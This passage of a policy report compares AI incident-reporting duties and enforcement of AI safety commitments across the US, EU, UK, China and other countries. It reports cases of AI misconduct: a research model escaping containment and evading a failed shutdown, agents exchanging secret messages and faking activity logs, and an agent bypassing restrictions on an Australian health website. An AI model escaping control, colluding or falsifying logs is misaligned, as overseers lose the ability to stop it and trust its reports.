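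Outsiders also cannot easily check whether companies comply. Developers file their reports confidentially, and the law's text, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from California's public records law. Confidentiality makes sense because a report may describe a weakness that others could exploit. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

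California also gets some information before an incident occurs. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* says that developers must submit periodic summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally.

The EU's definition is wider than California's because it includes serious damage to property or the environment well below $1 billion. Under the Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to file one. The AI Act also has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software.

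The British and Chinese duties in the table fall mainly on the organisation whose systems fail, which can hide a pattern across incidents. If the same AI agent disrupts a hospital in Leeds and a port in Dover, each operator knows about its own incident, but the developer may be the only one that could connect the two.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training and had meant to keep offline gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

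OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reported. OpenAI also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved.

The public learned of the event on Friday 25 September, five days after it happened. It is unclear whether OpenAI told any government earlier. If OpenAI had filed a report in California, the public could not have seen it.

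OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the event to anyone:

- In California, nobody had died or suffered an injury, so only the rule on deception could apply. A model that uses a gap in its restrictions to look for an answer is not necessarily deceiving anyone. The event also looks less serious than the July hack, which the state had already judged to be below the threshold. If the rule had applied, the deadline would have been 5 October, four days after the pause ended.
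- New York's law was not yet in force, and its definition is the same as California's. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 September, two days before the public announcement.
- In the EU, the AI Act largely exempts research on models that are not yet on the market. The Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches would have ended on 25 September, but there is no sign that the model broke into anybody's system. The position is not completely clear, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for California's law and the EU's, covers some internal models that might get around oversight.
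- The British and Chinese rules did not apply, because the event did not disrupt an essential service in Britain or a network in China.

The British proposals might not have helped either. Requiring hospitals and utilities to report near misses would not cover a training run at an American company. To learn about such an event, Britain would need to require developers to report it or reach an agreement with them.

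OpenAI's disclosure was therefore probably voluntary. The company had published its first reports under a new disclosure framework on 17 September, three days before the event, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if staff disagree, an internal safety group decides. This is a good policy, but OpenAI can change it at any time.

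In another case, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions in June on a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened individual patients' records, but the Australian authorities did not hear about the incident until September. None of the rules in the table would have required OpenAI to tell them, because each rule serves the government that made it. Developers have no general duty to warn another country when their agents bypass restrictions on systems there.

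### Making sure a model can be stopped

The failed shutdown on 20 September is the most worrying part of the episode, because shutdown was the safeguard meant to work after the others had failed. In October, OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models without internet access (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞, a central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function, and output also stops if the control system breaks down. This is much faster than the two and a half hours it took on 20 September, but the 35 seconds are counted from the order, which a person or program still has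 to give.

No rule in the table requires a company to have such a system. In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have made frontier developers keep a kill switch and undergo annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 contains neither requirement. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has promoted a federal bill that would require AI companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models. In Britain, Richard Wainwright of the software company Okta called on ministers to consider kill switches as part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

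OpenAI already had an automatic shutdown in September, so a law that only required one would have made no difference. A useful law would also require companies to test the shutdown regularly, as building owners must test fire alarms, and to report any failure to officials.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

The September event caused no known harm, but it revealed a gap in a leading company's network controls and a shutdown that did not work. Other developers could have the same faults. If a law requires reporting only when an incident causes harm, officials may not learn that a shutdown is faulty until it has failed to stop something serious.

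Arnold and Llerena therefore want reporting to depend on what would most improve the government's understanding of risk, such as unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities or security failures. They also want the laws to cover unreleased models, which are often more capable than public ones and may have fewer safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, similarly urges California to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It presents such evidence as a way to avoid both regulating too early and waiting too long while the risks grow.

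There are reasonable objections to requiring companies to report more incidents. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cyber incident at an AI company reportable. Engineers shouldn't have to fill in forms while they are trying to stop a model. A state office may lack people who can tell important reports from trivial ones. Companies that look hardest for bad behaviour would also have the most to report, which could discourage them from looking.

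Most of these problems have practical solutions. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and details after the emergency, longer deadlines for less serious events, and reports that combine incidents without naming the company. A government could require a short confidential notice within 72 hours whenever a frontier model escapes its restrictions or a shutdown fails, and ask for a full report only if the notice looked serious. This would add little work, since OpenAI voluntarily published more than that within five days. The recipient would need technical staff and permission to warn other governments.

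Reporting deadlines usually start when the company discovers an incident, so they don't help if nobody notices it. Baker noted that the Australian breach took months to detect and disclose, and argued that reporting duties need to come with proper monitoring of agents as they run.

The final stage, review, also depends heavily on the company's consent. After the July hack, OpenAI let two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But the investigation covered only 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. An official investigator with legal powers could have asked about both.

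## Which commitments can be enforced?

A commitment is enforceable if someone outside the organisation that made it can impose a cost for breaking it. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model will help people make poisons, then skips the test to launch a week earlier. The possible consequences, from weakest to strongest, are:

1. Publicity: a former employee tells a newspaper. Customers may complain, but the company can ignore them.
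2. Conditions on public money or contracts: a health ministry stops buying the model. This matters only to a company that wants the ministry's business.
3. Audits: an outside specialist asks for the test results and finds that there are none. The audit punishes nobody, but it gives evidence to people who can.
4. Fines: a regulator or a court makes the company pay.
5. Orders to restrict or withdraw a model: the company has to stop selling the model until it has run the test.

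This order is only approximate, since a rich company might mind losing a defence contract more than paying a small fine.

| Means | US | UK | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | White House accord; published safety frameworks under state laws | AISI's published test results | Summaries of safety reports, where needed | Lists of registered services |
| Public money or contracts | DNA screening rules for federal grantees; bias rules for models that agencies buy | Little used for frontier AI | Little used for frontier AI | Limits on AI agents in state bodies |
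| Audits | Voluntary under the accord; compulsory in Illinois from 2028 | Voluntary testing by AISI | Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice; Commission can appoint experts | Security assessment before launch |
| Fines | State laws, mostly up to $1 million for a violation | None specific to frontier models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law |
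| Orders to restrict or withdraw a model | None for failing a safety test | None for failing a safety test | Yes | Yes, for public services |

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The main federal agreement with AI developers, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, relies almost entirely on publicity. President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, although "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any person. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that an order signed the same day made it the government's preferred term in official documents. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) confirms that the accord uses the term in this broad sense. The accord's commitments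 therefore apply to frontier models that companies already sell.

The signatories agreed to set up four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
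- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies have long had their finances audited in a similar way. But a financial auditor follows accounting standards that someone else wrote, and can lose its licence for approving false accounts. AI auditing has no comparable standards yet, and under the accord the AI companies themselves will meet to develop them.

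The accord has no penalties and leaves policing to the companies (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The accord includes a statement that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, which is compatible with Amodei's view.

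At first the accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met Trump's AI task force and agreed the following dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
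| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it owns. The promise on board review is the weakest because it says only that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

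These dates make publicity more useful for enforcement, because on 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask all six companies who their auditor is. But the companies set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire a firm on 30 December and wait two years for its report. The auditors also report to the company's own board, so the public may never hear about a serious fault they find.

Some important developers did not sign the accord, including Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models.

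Officials could still find ways to enforce the accord. American law bans deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission could bring a case against a company that advertised an independent audit it never had. Agencies could also refuse to buy models from companies that break the accord. Foley & Lardner's *What the New Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity Means* (2026) similarly warned companies that purchasing conditions could make June's voluntary review scheme compulsory.

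### Compulsory audits

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which lawyers at Morrison Foerster describe as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in the House of Representatives by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits, according to *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office. The bill would also create a public register of large frontier developers, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry.

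That last provision deals with the main weakness of private audits, which is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI auditors have even more reason to please their clients, because only a few companies build frontier models and losing one could cost an auditor a large share of its income.

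### EU fines and orders

The European Union has the strongest powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if a developer breaks the AI Act's rules on these models, gives false information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores an order to reduce a risk. The developer can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

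Before the Commission uses its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, it can open a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. This is a good way to use a voluntary promise, because the developer chooses a solution its engineers think will work and then has to carry it out.

The Act also gives the voluntary Code of Practice some force, because a signatory that ignores the Code loses its easiest way to show that it obeys the law.

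The Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer yet, and may not for years. In December 2023, it opened formal proceedings against the social network X under another law, the Digital Services Act, and it took two years to impose its first fine, of €120 million. A developer may release several models in that time. Orders to restrict a model could therefore matter more than fines, if the Commission is willing to issue them before finishing a long investigation.

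### Fines under American state laws

California's SB 53 requires incident reports, makes the largest AI companies publish their safety protocols, and protects employees who expose dangers, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from Scott Wiener's office. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

A large developer also breaks the law if it doesn't follow the safety framework it has published. Because companies write these frameworks themselves, this gives them a reason to keep the wording vague. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were not necessary in this case. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case over the release.

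SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a major change. The law therefore prevents a company from secretly ignoring a promise, but the company can still drop the promise if it does so openly.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators had passed a stronger version, with fines of up to $10 million and $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after they agreed to cut the fines and bring the text closer to California's law, which has no such ban.

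These fines are small for the companies. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion earns $1 million in about 13 minutes. Under the AI Act, the same company could face a fine of $1.2 billion. A lawsuit by a state would still embarrass the company and could reveal internal documents, so the state laws probably work more through publicity than through fines.

### Chinese controls and plans for legislation

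Besides refusing to register a public AI service, Chinese regulators can warn a company, order it to correct a violation or suspend its service. The size of a fine depends on which other law the company has broken. In the most serious cases, the amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. That is close to the American state fines, but a Chinese company would lose far more money if it could not sell its chatbot in China.

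China has also used its powers more often than the others. Its 2025 campaign, which dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, had no American or European equivalent. But most of its enforcement concerns content and registration, and companies have little chance of publicly challenging the regulator. China has shown that it can quickly take an AI product off the market, but not that it would do so because a model was good at hacking.

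China still has no general AI law. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft, but the plan for 2025 did not. On 3 November 2026, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Those standards could cover training and internal use, which the current rules on public-facing services leave out. The agency cannot pass laws, so the promise depends on the cabinet and the legislature.

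### Britain's missing AI bill

Britain has less power to enforce AI commitments than the EU or China. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, ministers promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. They have not introduced a bill to do so.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the nearest substitute for binding rules on frontier AI developers. As introduced, it would allow fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches. They would apply to operators of essential services and some of their suppliers, so OpenAI or Google could be fined over a frontier model only if ministers extended the bill to AI developers.

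### Attempts to make testing compulsory in Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace voluntary testing with legal duties. In July 2026 the office of Mark Warner (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, announced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require the most advanced models to go through a secure testing environment before deployment. Developers would have to register a frontier model and give the National Security Agency its weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the fine for failing to comply at no less than $100,000 for each day the model remains available.

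The bill would be a large change from the present voluntary scheme, but it would not let the agency stop a release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that a developer would not have to wait for testing to finish before releasing a model. A company could hand over its model on time, learn on day 20 that it was dangerous and legally launch it the next day. Officials would at least know about the danger and could warn hospitals, banks and power companies.

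Senators from both parties considered a stronger law. Semafor reported that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were preparing a bill on catastrophic risks. It also reported that no other AI safety bill had a real chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said the bill would address biological and nuclear threats. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft from September, apparently of the same bill, included a duty of care for AI companies and a power for the government to block unsafe models.

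The power to block models became one of the obstacles to the bill. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, summarising a report by the news site Punchbowl, disagreements with Anthropic put the bill on hold. The company wanted developers to have to tell the public about the risks of their systems, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a lasting power to seek injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bill before the November elections.

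Senators also tried to pass two other bills by unanimous consent, which avoids a vote but fails if a single senator objects. In mid-September a senator blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill from the Republican John Kennedy, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, and Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

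One senator can stop a bill this way, so the two failures are weak evidence of how a majority would vote. The stalled talks are better evidence of how hard it will be to pass a law, because the senators involved had the majority leader's support and still could not agree on the enforcement powers.

### Federal moves against state laws

The binding American rules on frontier models are state laws, and the Trump administration wants to replace them with a single national standard. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Conditions on public money can weaken safety rules as well as enforce them. Miller Johnson's *New Executive Order Promotes Minimally Burdensome Federal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order required officials to set conditions on some of the broadband money that states receive, giving priority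 to states whose AI laws fit federal policy.

The order does not itself cancel any state law, because under the US Constitution normally only Congress or an agency acting within its legal powers can do that, according to JD Supra's *White House Issues Executive Order*. The administration therefore has to win in court or persuade Congress. In March 2026 it recommended legislation for a national standard, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), but Congress has not passed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against an earlier attempt to stop states from regulating AI, as Mark Warner's office noted when it criticized the new proposal.

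The three main state laws on frontier models are similar so far, and all use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Differences between state rules therefore cost developers less than supporters of a national standard suggest. Their concern is still reasonable, because a developer that had to satisfy fifty different definitions of a dangerous model would spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on testing.

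Whether a federal override would weaken enforcement depends on what Congress put in place of the state laws. The Senate draft from September would have cancelled those laws but let the federal government block unsafe models, a power no state has. An override that imposed no new duties would remove California's fines and Illinois's audits, leaving the accord as the main check on American developers.

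### Can voluntary agreements last?

Voluntary agreements can be adopted and changed faster than laws. The accord came soon after three of its six signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, and it already covers that behaviour. More than five years passed between the proposal of the AI Act and the date when a model developer could first be fined under it. If a test turns out to be useless, signatories can also change a voluntary agreement at their next meeting, whereas a statute can only be changed by a legislature.

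Some voluntary commitments become law. Leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before California required them, which gave legislators a working model to copy and made it harder for companies to claim that the requirement was impossible to meet. The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws see a use for voluntary commitments as well as laws. In early September 2026, they asked AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, with independent checks of each company's compliance, according to Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026). The White House accord includes auditors but does not commit companies to slowing development.

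The main objection to voluntary commitments is that a company can abandon them when they become expensive. Anthropic's recent history supports this objection. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause the training or release of more capable models if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not.

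The company argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It also said that tests often left it unclear whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, that politicians had become less willing to regulate AI, and that no single company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards. It replaced the old commitments with a promise to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

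These are serious reasons, and Anthropic changed its policy openly. But competition existed in 2023 too, and the promise to pause was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold when pausing would hurt the company. Nobody outside Anthropic could make it keep that promise. Even SB 53, which was already in force, only requires a developer to explain such a change.

The accord's promises are easier to keep than a promise to delay a model. Hiring an auditor costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and all six companies have agreed to do it by the same date, so none loses ground to the others. Delaying a model for six months could cost billions of dollars and let a rival take the lead. Voluntary agreements are therefore a reasonable way to start audits and develop standards for them, but a poor way to ensure that a company stops when its model is dangerous.

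Anthropic's own argument supports a law for that case, because a rule that applies to every developer would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone. Congress could answer the company's reported objection to a lasting injunction power by adding the safeguards any emergency power needs, such as quick court review, and by limiting the power to models that fail a test agreed in advance. Foreign developers would have to obey the same order to sell their models in the United States, but no American court could stop them from training more powerful ones at home.

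## What do countries outside the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom commit to?

Most countries depend on frontier models built by companies in the United States or China. Criminals can misuse these models against people anywhere, but most governments can't test them before release or influence the decision to release them. If a new American model makes it easy to break into old hospital software, a hospital in Brisbane is as exposed as one in Boston, but Australian officials may first hear of the danger from the developer's launch announcement. They may also hear late when something goes wrong. In the Medicare case, the Australian authorities learned in September 2026 what an OpenAI agent had done in June.

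Such a government can make rules for companies that want to sell in its market, and it can cooperate with countries that do have access. Rules work better for Japan than for a country of two million people, which a developer could leave out of a launch.

| Country | Main texts | Testing body | Incident reporting | Penalties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI law of 2025; second basic plan, July 2026 | Japan AI Safety Institute | A planned bill would make it compulsory for advanced AI | None yet; planned in the bill |
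| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | AI Safety Research Institute | Developers of the largest models must monitor and respond to incidents | Up to 30 million won, suspended for at least a year |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within 6 hours | None in the guidelines |
| Singapore | National AI Strategy 2.0, 2023 | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Critical infrastructure, within 2 hours | None in the strategy |
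| Australia | National AI Plan, December 2025 | Australian AI Safety Institute | Critical infrastructure, within 12 hours if the impact is significant | None in the plan |
| Canada | AI strategy of 2017; voluntary code of 2023 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federally regulated banks, within 24 hours | None in the code |

### Japan's reliance on cooperation

Japan's AI law of May 2025 is mainly meant to promote AI. It lists criminal use, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as risks, but its main requirement for companies is that they "must cooperate" with government measures, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). The government writes guidelines, studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and advises companies. The law contains no penalties, although Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that officials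 can publish the name of a business that violates its obligations.

The law also requires a basic plan, which is Japan's national AI strategy. The cabinet approved the first plan in December 2025 and replaced it less than seven months later because AI agents had developed so quickly. Ministers drafted the revision with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

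*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists technical, social and national security risks. One technical risk is a chain of malfunctions that causes a large-scale failure. For example, a supermarket's AI agent might misread a flood warning and cancel its orders, and the supplier's agent might respond by stopping production. The social risks include job losses and confusion over who is responsible for an agent's actions. The security risks include agents that find weaknesses in systems and attack them on their own. The plan also commits the government to responding to fraud, disinformation and terrorism that uses chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

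Japan's most developed commitments are on cyber defence. Under a package called Project YATA-Shield, the government will use frontier models to search its critical systems for vulnerabilities, warn infrastructure operators, and try out stronger defences in sectors such as finance before extending them to others. Japan's AI Safety Institute will test frontier models for threats to national security, collect reports of vulnerabilities and incidents, and share information in a crisis. A draft of the first plan had promised to double the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The second plan lists the ministries responsible for each measure but sets no deadlines or budgets for the measures on risk.

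In November 2026 a Japanese government working group reported that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries officials carried out under Japan's AI law, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). A legal duty to cooperate has little effect if companies can ignore it without consequences, but the group did not identify the companies or the inquiries, so it is hard to judge how much the refusals mattered.

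Japan's government now plans to add penalties to its AI law. An official panel outlined the bill on 27 November, but ministers had yet to submit it to parliament, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Companies that provide advanced AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The bill is partly a response to the danger of AI getting out of control, according to a Kyodo report carried in Sina's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026).

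The working group wanted companies to face penalties for refusing to give the government information or ignoring an order to improve, but not simply for developing a dangerous model or having a weak safeguard. This would give companies clear warning and avoid punishing research, but officials would have to know about a weak safeguard before they could order a company to fix it. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the maximum fine would be 100 million yen (about $628,000), with up to a year in prison for individuals.

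Foreign companies would be covered if people in Japan use their services to a certain extent. The working group has not said how capable a model must be to be covered. It wants to avoid putting the same duties on a firm that only builds another company's model into its own product, since the original provider is better placed to make the model safe.

The companies Japan consulted disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Anthropic's Japanese branch said voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers. Google asked the government not to impose duties before a model's release, and to limit incident reports to cases of serious actual harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, an AI company in the SoftBank group, warned that rules that did not reach foreign services would put the whole burden on Japanese firms. Because Japan imports most of its frontier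 AI, such rules would also miss the most capable models.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea put legal duties into effect first and postponed the penalties. According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), its law covers three areas: "high-impact" AI, the safety of high-performance AI, and the transparency of generative AI. Korean officials called the safety duties for frontier AI a world first. That is fair only if they meant the first by a single country, because the EU already had such duties for its members and California's law had taken effect three weeks earlier.

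South Korea's safety duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*. This threshold is the same as California's and ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* reported that only a few of the most advanced systems were expected to face the extra requirements. The developer of a model above the threshold must manage risks throughout the model's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the government (MARKKOREA, 2026).

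A threshold based on the number of calculations used to train a model is easy to state but hard for an importing country to check. Developers often keep that number secret, and Korean officials cannot inspect data centres in the United States. The threshold would also miss small specialised models such as Evo 2.

South Korea's fines are low, at most 30 million won (about $20,400), which is roughly a fiftieth of California's maximum for a violation. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists grounds for a fine that include failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, refusing an inspection and disobeying an order to correct a violation. A developer that neglects its safety duties therefore seems likely to be fined only after it ignores an order, much as the Japanese working group proposes. The government's power to suspend a service that threatens safety, which AlgeriaTech also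 describes, is a more serious sanction.

Even these fines are on hold. When the science ministry published the draft rules in November 2025, it promised a grace period of at least one year (Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*). AlgeriaTech says fines can begin on 22 January 2027, but the ministry could wait longer because one year is the minimum.

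Accounts differ on whether South Korea's grace period suspends investigations as well as fines. AlgeriaTech reports that officials can still investigate companies and issue orders. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reported that the grace period covers both fact-finding investigations and fines. Yoo's account is more likely to describe what officials do, because it reported the government's own announcement on the eve of the law's start. If the ministry does not investigate, it will rarely find anything to correct.

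Critics think the government has removed the law's substance. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes official documents in which the ministry said the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also points out that the government added the word "strategy" to the name of the law's main oversight body, the "National AI Committee".

The ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*), and it opened a help desk for companies. The law may already be changing what foreign companies do. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration advises American firms to check that they comply before launching a product in South Korea. Even without fines, a company has some reason to follow this advice, to avoid redesigning a product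 in 2027.

South Korea protects against misuse through criminal law as well as its AI law. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes sexually explicit AI images, mostly of underage girls, as one of the problems behind the AI law. Since 2024, it has been a crime even to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, so prosecutors don't have to wait for the AI law's grace period to end.

South Korea is still in a stronger position than Japan because its duties and powers are already in law, and the government can start to use them without going back to parliament. Japan's penalties depend on a bill that could change or stall. But Japan's second plan is more specific about cyber defence, which would help against an attack whichever AI model the attacker used.

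### India, Singapore, Australia and Canada

India's AI Governance Guidelines, published by its electronics ministry in November 2025, name risks including deepfakes, poisoned training data, cyber attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control. The guidelines recommend using existing laws rather than passing a general AI law, and propose a national database of AI incidents. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, works through a network of universities and other partners.

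India's binding rules mostly cover networks and platforms. Since 2022, organisations have had to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, to the national response team within six hours. Rules from February 2026 require labels on realistic AI-generated content and give platforms three hours to remove unlawful material after an official order. India also has one of the world's largest groups of chatbot users, so developers have a strong commercial reason to listen to its government, even without an AI law.

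Singapore has a much smaller market and has tried to become useful to others instead. Ethos' *Strategising AI at the National Level* (2025) explains that Singapore's first AI strategy, in 2019, concentrated on particular sectors, while the second, in 2023, covers the use of AI throughout the economy. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026) found that Singapore strongly emphasises safety, standards and testing, and considered it a model for countries with limited resources.

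In January 2026, Singapore published voluntary guidance on AI agents. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach and to decide in advance when a person must approve its actions. Singapore places stricter duties on essential services, where the owner of a critical computer system must report a serious cyber incident within two hours. A 2024 law bans deepfakes of election candidates and allows fines of up to S$1 million for platforms that disobey an order to remove one.

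Australia considered compulsory safety rules for high-risk AI in 2024, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on existing laws and regulators. The government gave A$29.9 million to a new AI Safety Institute to examine the risks in advanced models and the harm people suffer from AI. Publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent can lead to six years in prison. Operators of critical infrastructure have 12 hours to report a cyber incident with a significant impact, and 72 hours for a less serious one. These duties fall on the operator, so they would not have made OpenAI report the Medicare incident sooner.

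Canada published one of the first national AI strategies in 2017, and ministers began work on a new one in 2025. The first was mainly about research and talent and, according to Ethos, also aimed to advance equity and diversity. Canada addressed misuse more directly in 2023 with a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI, which includes assessing the risk of malicious use before release. A proposed AI law would have imposed fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, studies and tests models but cannot compel developers to provide them.

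### Does criminal law fill the gap in Egypt?

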